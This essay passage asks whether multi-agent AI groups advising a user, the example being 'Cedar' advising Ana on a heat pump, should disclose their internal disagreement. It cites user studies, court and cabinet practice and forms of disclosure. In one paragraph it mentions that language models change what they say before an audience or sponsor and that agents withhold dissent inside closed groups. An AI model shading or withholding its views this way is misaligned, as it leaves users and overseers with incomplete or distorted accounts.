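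When advisers do disagree, people react strongly. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs and asked them to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted a second date. Each AI was right 70% of the time, and the participants alone were right about 64%.

On the income task, people changed their first answer 84% of the time when a unanimous panel of three contradicted it, and 44% of the time when the panel was split. People who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time against a unanimous panel, compared with 60% against a split one. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Following a unanimous panel was still sensible overall, because those panels were usually right.

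In panels of five, a single dissenter cut the rate of switching from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. When the panel split three to two, people became less confident on two of the three tasks, and the advice did not make them significantly more accurate on any. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. But a majority of one is weak evidence even when the advisers are independent, so perhaps the advice could not have improved accuracy much, and the drop in confidence may have been reasonable.

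A growing majority can be persuasive too. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people in group chats with three agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start. When one agent opposed them at first and the other two later joined it, people's confidence rose later and stayed high. Lee and Lee attribute these effects to the pattern of agreement rather than to what the agents wrote, but the two are hard to separate here because three opponents also produce more opposing arguments than one.

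So people respond to what they learn about a group's agreement, as the first premise requires. The argument for disclosure also depends on their responding in the right direction, and the experiment closest to Cedar's situation casts doubt on whether they do. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw one piece of AI advice based on a car's photographs and specifications together. Half also saw the same model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

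The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right exactly 75% of the time, whether or not the two partial judgments agreed. Agreement therefore didn't indicate accuracy, but seeing it still made people more likely to follow the advice, while seeing disagreement had almost no effect. When people saw agreement, they followed good advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, and rejected bad advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%.

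The disagreement did not predict mistakes in this experiment, so ignoring it did no harm. But the participants could not have known that, and they might well ignore a disagreement that did predict mistakes. Mishra and colleagues suggest that designers show the partial judgments only when they conflict, explain the conflict, and state what it means for reliability. If Cedar only wrote "3–1" under its advice, Ana might not know what to do with it, and she might trust "4–0" far more than agreement among four copies of one model warrants. Lee and Lee also suggest that the interface show whether the agents share tools, memory or sources.

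### What disclosure costs

The fourth premise is true of computing. Counting votes needs no extra model calls, and DiscoUQ needs one for each question on which the members disagree. The other burdens of disclosure fall on the listener, the members and anyone the group represents.

The most obvious problem with disclosing disagreement is that it clutters replies. A user who has just written "Hi!" does not want an account of how the group chose "Talk?" as its reply. Even Ana would probably stop reading if every reply about her heating came with a list of objections. The group can avoid this by reporting a disagreement only when it could change what the listener does. But once Ana knows that Cedar mentions serious disagreements, she will take an unqualified reply as a sign that there were none. Cedar would then have to apply the rule consistently, and Ana would still need to know that its members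 share a model.

Members may also have secrets to keep. One may be a person who spoke in confidence, or an agent that has read a document Ana isn't allowed to see. Cedar can usually report an objection without naming its source, or say it has a reservation it can't explain. But in a group of two, anyone who knows one member's view can work out the other's, and an unexplained reservation may reveal that a secret document exists. Sometimes the group will have to say nothing about the disagreement, but it still should not describe its reply as unanimous.

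Bargaining raises a stronger objection. Leeds and Gasper expect a group to act as someone's personal representative in talks with other chatbots. Suppose Cedar negotiates with an installer on Ana's behalf and rejects a price of £11,000 on a tie-break, after its four agents split two to two. If the installer finds out how close the vote was, it will hold out for the full price, at Ana's expense. This is a good reason for Cedar to withhold the vote from the installer, but not from Ana. If all three are in the same conversation, Cedar will need a private channel to her.

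Finally, members may become guarded if they expect others to read their objections. People do, and language models can change what they say when an audience or a sponsor is present. But agents also withhold dissent inside closed groups, so secrecy doesn't guarantee candour. What a developer tells the agents about dissent may matter more than whether their objections stay secret, as it did in the experiments of Mansuri and colleagues.

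When the members are people, a program can raise the objection for them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two ways of doing this in groups with junior and senior members. In one, an AI agent posted its own counterarguments. Junior members were more satisfied, felt less marginalised, and felt no less safe speaking up. In the other, juniors could also message the agent privately, and it paraphrased their messages and posted them among its own counterarguments so that nobody could tell whose each argument was. The paper describes the first method as the safer default and warns that the minority can end up worse off if the group ignores the agent's interventions. The second method has a further drawback for an outsider like Ana, because it protects the dissenter by hiding whether any member holds the objection, which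 she would want to know.

### Courts, cabinets and intelligence estimates

Human institutions have made the same choice in different ways. The US Supreme Court publishes its dissents, with the names of the judges who wrote and joined them. A dissent doesn't change who wins the case, but it shows lawyers where the majority's reasoning can be challenged, and later courts sometimes adopt the dissent's reasoning instead. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment and keeps its votes secret. National governments nominate its judges for renewable six-year terms, so a judge could lose the job over a published vote.

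A court that publishes dissents may still want to appear united. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. According to historians, Justice Stanley Reed had been prepared to dissent, but Chief Justice Earl Warren persuaded him that a divided ruling would encourage resistance. The unanimous vote therefore did not show that all nine justices had reached the same view independently.

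A British cabinet argues in private and then takes one public position. Ministers who cannot defend that position are expected to resign, as Robin Cook did in 2003 over the invasion of Iraq. The rule lets ministers speak freely and change their minds, and it gives Parliament one government to hold to account. But prime ministers suspended the rule for the referendums on Europe in 1975 and 2016, and the government normally opens cabinet minutes to the public after about twenty years.

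US National Intelligence Estimates combine the views of several agencies and record where an agency disagrees. An October 2002 estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented at length, and the Department of Energy thought that the aluminium tubes cited as key evidence were unsuitable for enriching uranium. A public version released the same month left out some of the dissents and many of the qualifications. Members of Congress could read the full text, but the *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that only a handful of senators had read beyond the summary.

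The best model for a submind depends on what it is doing. A group that advises someone is much like the agencies behind an estimate, because the reader has to decide and bear the consequences. A group that commits itself on someone's behalf, as Cedar does with the installer, is more like a cabinet. The events of 2002 also suggest that a dissent has to appear in the part people read.

### Forms of disclosure

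A vote count is the easiest form of disclosure to produce and check, but it doesn't give the probability that the answer is right. If each of five independent agents is right 80% of the time instead of 60%, a 3–2 majority is right 80% of the time and a 4–1 majority more than 98%. Ana would need to know how reliable the members are to learn much from the count. A group whose reply comes from a summarising model may have no votes to report. In a nested group, a count at the top leaves out any splits further down, and no count includes dissent that members withheld.

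A confidence figure is easier to use, as long as answers given with, say, 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The group therefore can't rely on asking its agents how sure they are. In Jiang's tests, the confidence that the majority's agents reported had a ranking score of 0.724, worse than a plain vote count. A model that read all five arguments and gave its own answer and confidence, much like Pitre and colleagues' moderator, scored 0.791, but its confidence figures were less accurate than the vote share. Even with a perfect figure, Ana would not know to check her insulation if Cedar told her only that it was 68% sure.

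A minority statement would give her that information. Cedar could write: "A heat pump would suit your house if the insulation is good enough. One of us doubts that it is, so have it surveyed first." *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) found that people relied less on a model's mistaken advice when they also read an argument against it, though the study covered only one task, spotting deceptive reviews. A minority statement can also mislead, because lone dissenters are usually wrong and a language model can make a weak objection sound convincing. The statement should therefore include the majority's reason for rejecting the objection.

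Developers can require the group's write-up to address its disagreements. In *pAI/MSc* (2026), a system for research on machine learning, three models from different companies draft a piece of work separately and criticise each other's drafts. A fourth combines the drafts and is instructed to address the disagreements and give reasons for its choices. The developers decided against a majority vote because they thought it would produce the blandest result.

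For advice like Cedar's, a short minority statement seems the best default. It takes only a sentence or two, can leave out names, works for disputes about values as well as facts, and gives the listener something to act on. A developer with a well-tested confidence figure could include that too, but few will have one for questions as open as Ana's.

A transcript on request is useful mostly to investigators. Leeds and Gasper, whose patent claims include a complete, readable log and human observers, present this transparency as an advantage over systems run by an overseer. They expect it to improve accountability and reduce finger-pointing.

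But a patent claim only defines what the inventors own, so it does not oblige anyone to keep a log or show it to users. The human observer could also be the operator's engineer rather than Ana. In one claim, the facilitator passes on a record of which reply won each round, but only to the members. The patent also allows members to hold private side conversations, some of them outside the system, which a log of the forum would presumably miss. Even a complete transcript helps only those who read it, and Ana, like a senator, is unlikely to read ninety pages.

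The most open option is to let all four agents speak under their own names. Ana could then question the fourth agent directly. But she would have to weigh four opinions herself, which is the work she wanted Cedar to do. Cedar would also no longer be a submind. This may be worth it when the decision is large and irreversible, or when the agents belong to companies with competing interests.

### Passing arguments between groups

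Some systems keep discussion groups small but pass arguments between them. *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2025) describes conversational swarm intelligence, a method that lets hundreds of people take part in one discussion. Software divides them into rooms of about four to seven and adds an AI agent, called a surrogate, to each room. The surrogate summarises what people in its room are saying, and surrogates in other rooms raise those points in their own conversations. Another program chooses which points to pass on, and favours those that challenge what people in a room currently believe. For thousands of people, the developers propose subgroups of subgroups.

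In a nested submind, usually only a group's decision reaches the next level. In this system, an objection that loses in one room can still win support in another. The surrogate also adjusts its wording to reflect how strongly people felt. The developers use a separate agent to contribute facts of its own, so participants can tell which points came from people and which from software.

The system's developers, whose company sells it, report impressive results, although researchers at Carnegie Mellon University took part in some of the studies. In one test, 240 people in 47 rooms estimated the number of gumballs in a jar with an average error of 12%, compared with 25% for combined survey answers and 55% for the average individual. In another, groups of 35 reached an IQ score of 128 together, compared with 115 for the most popular survey answers. These tests compared discussion with no discussion,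 so they don't show how much of the gain came from the surrogates rather than from people talking in small rooms.

A surrogate also speaks for several people as a single participant, so it has its own disclosure problem. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enhances Groupwise Deliberation* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for it to speak. It can name the room it has been observing and report what people there believe, or present the same point in the first person, as if it were its own opinion. The developers tell participants at the start where the surrogates' remarks come from. Even so, someone who reads "From my perspective" halfway through a discussion cannot tell whether the remark represents one person or a whole room. The software could easily add this information, since it already estimates how strongly each participant supports or opposes each suggestion,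 on a scale from −3 to +3.
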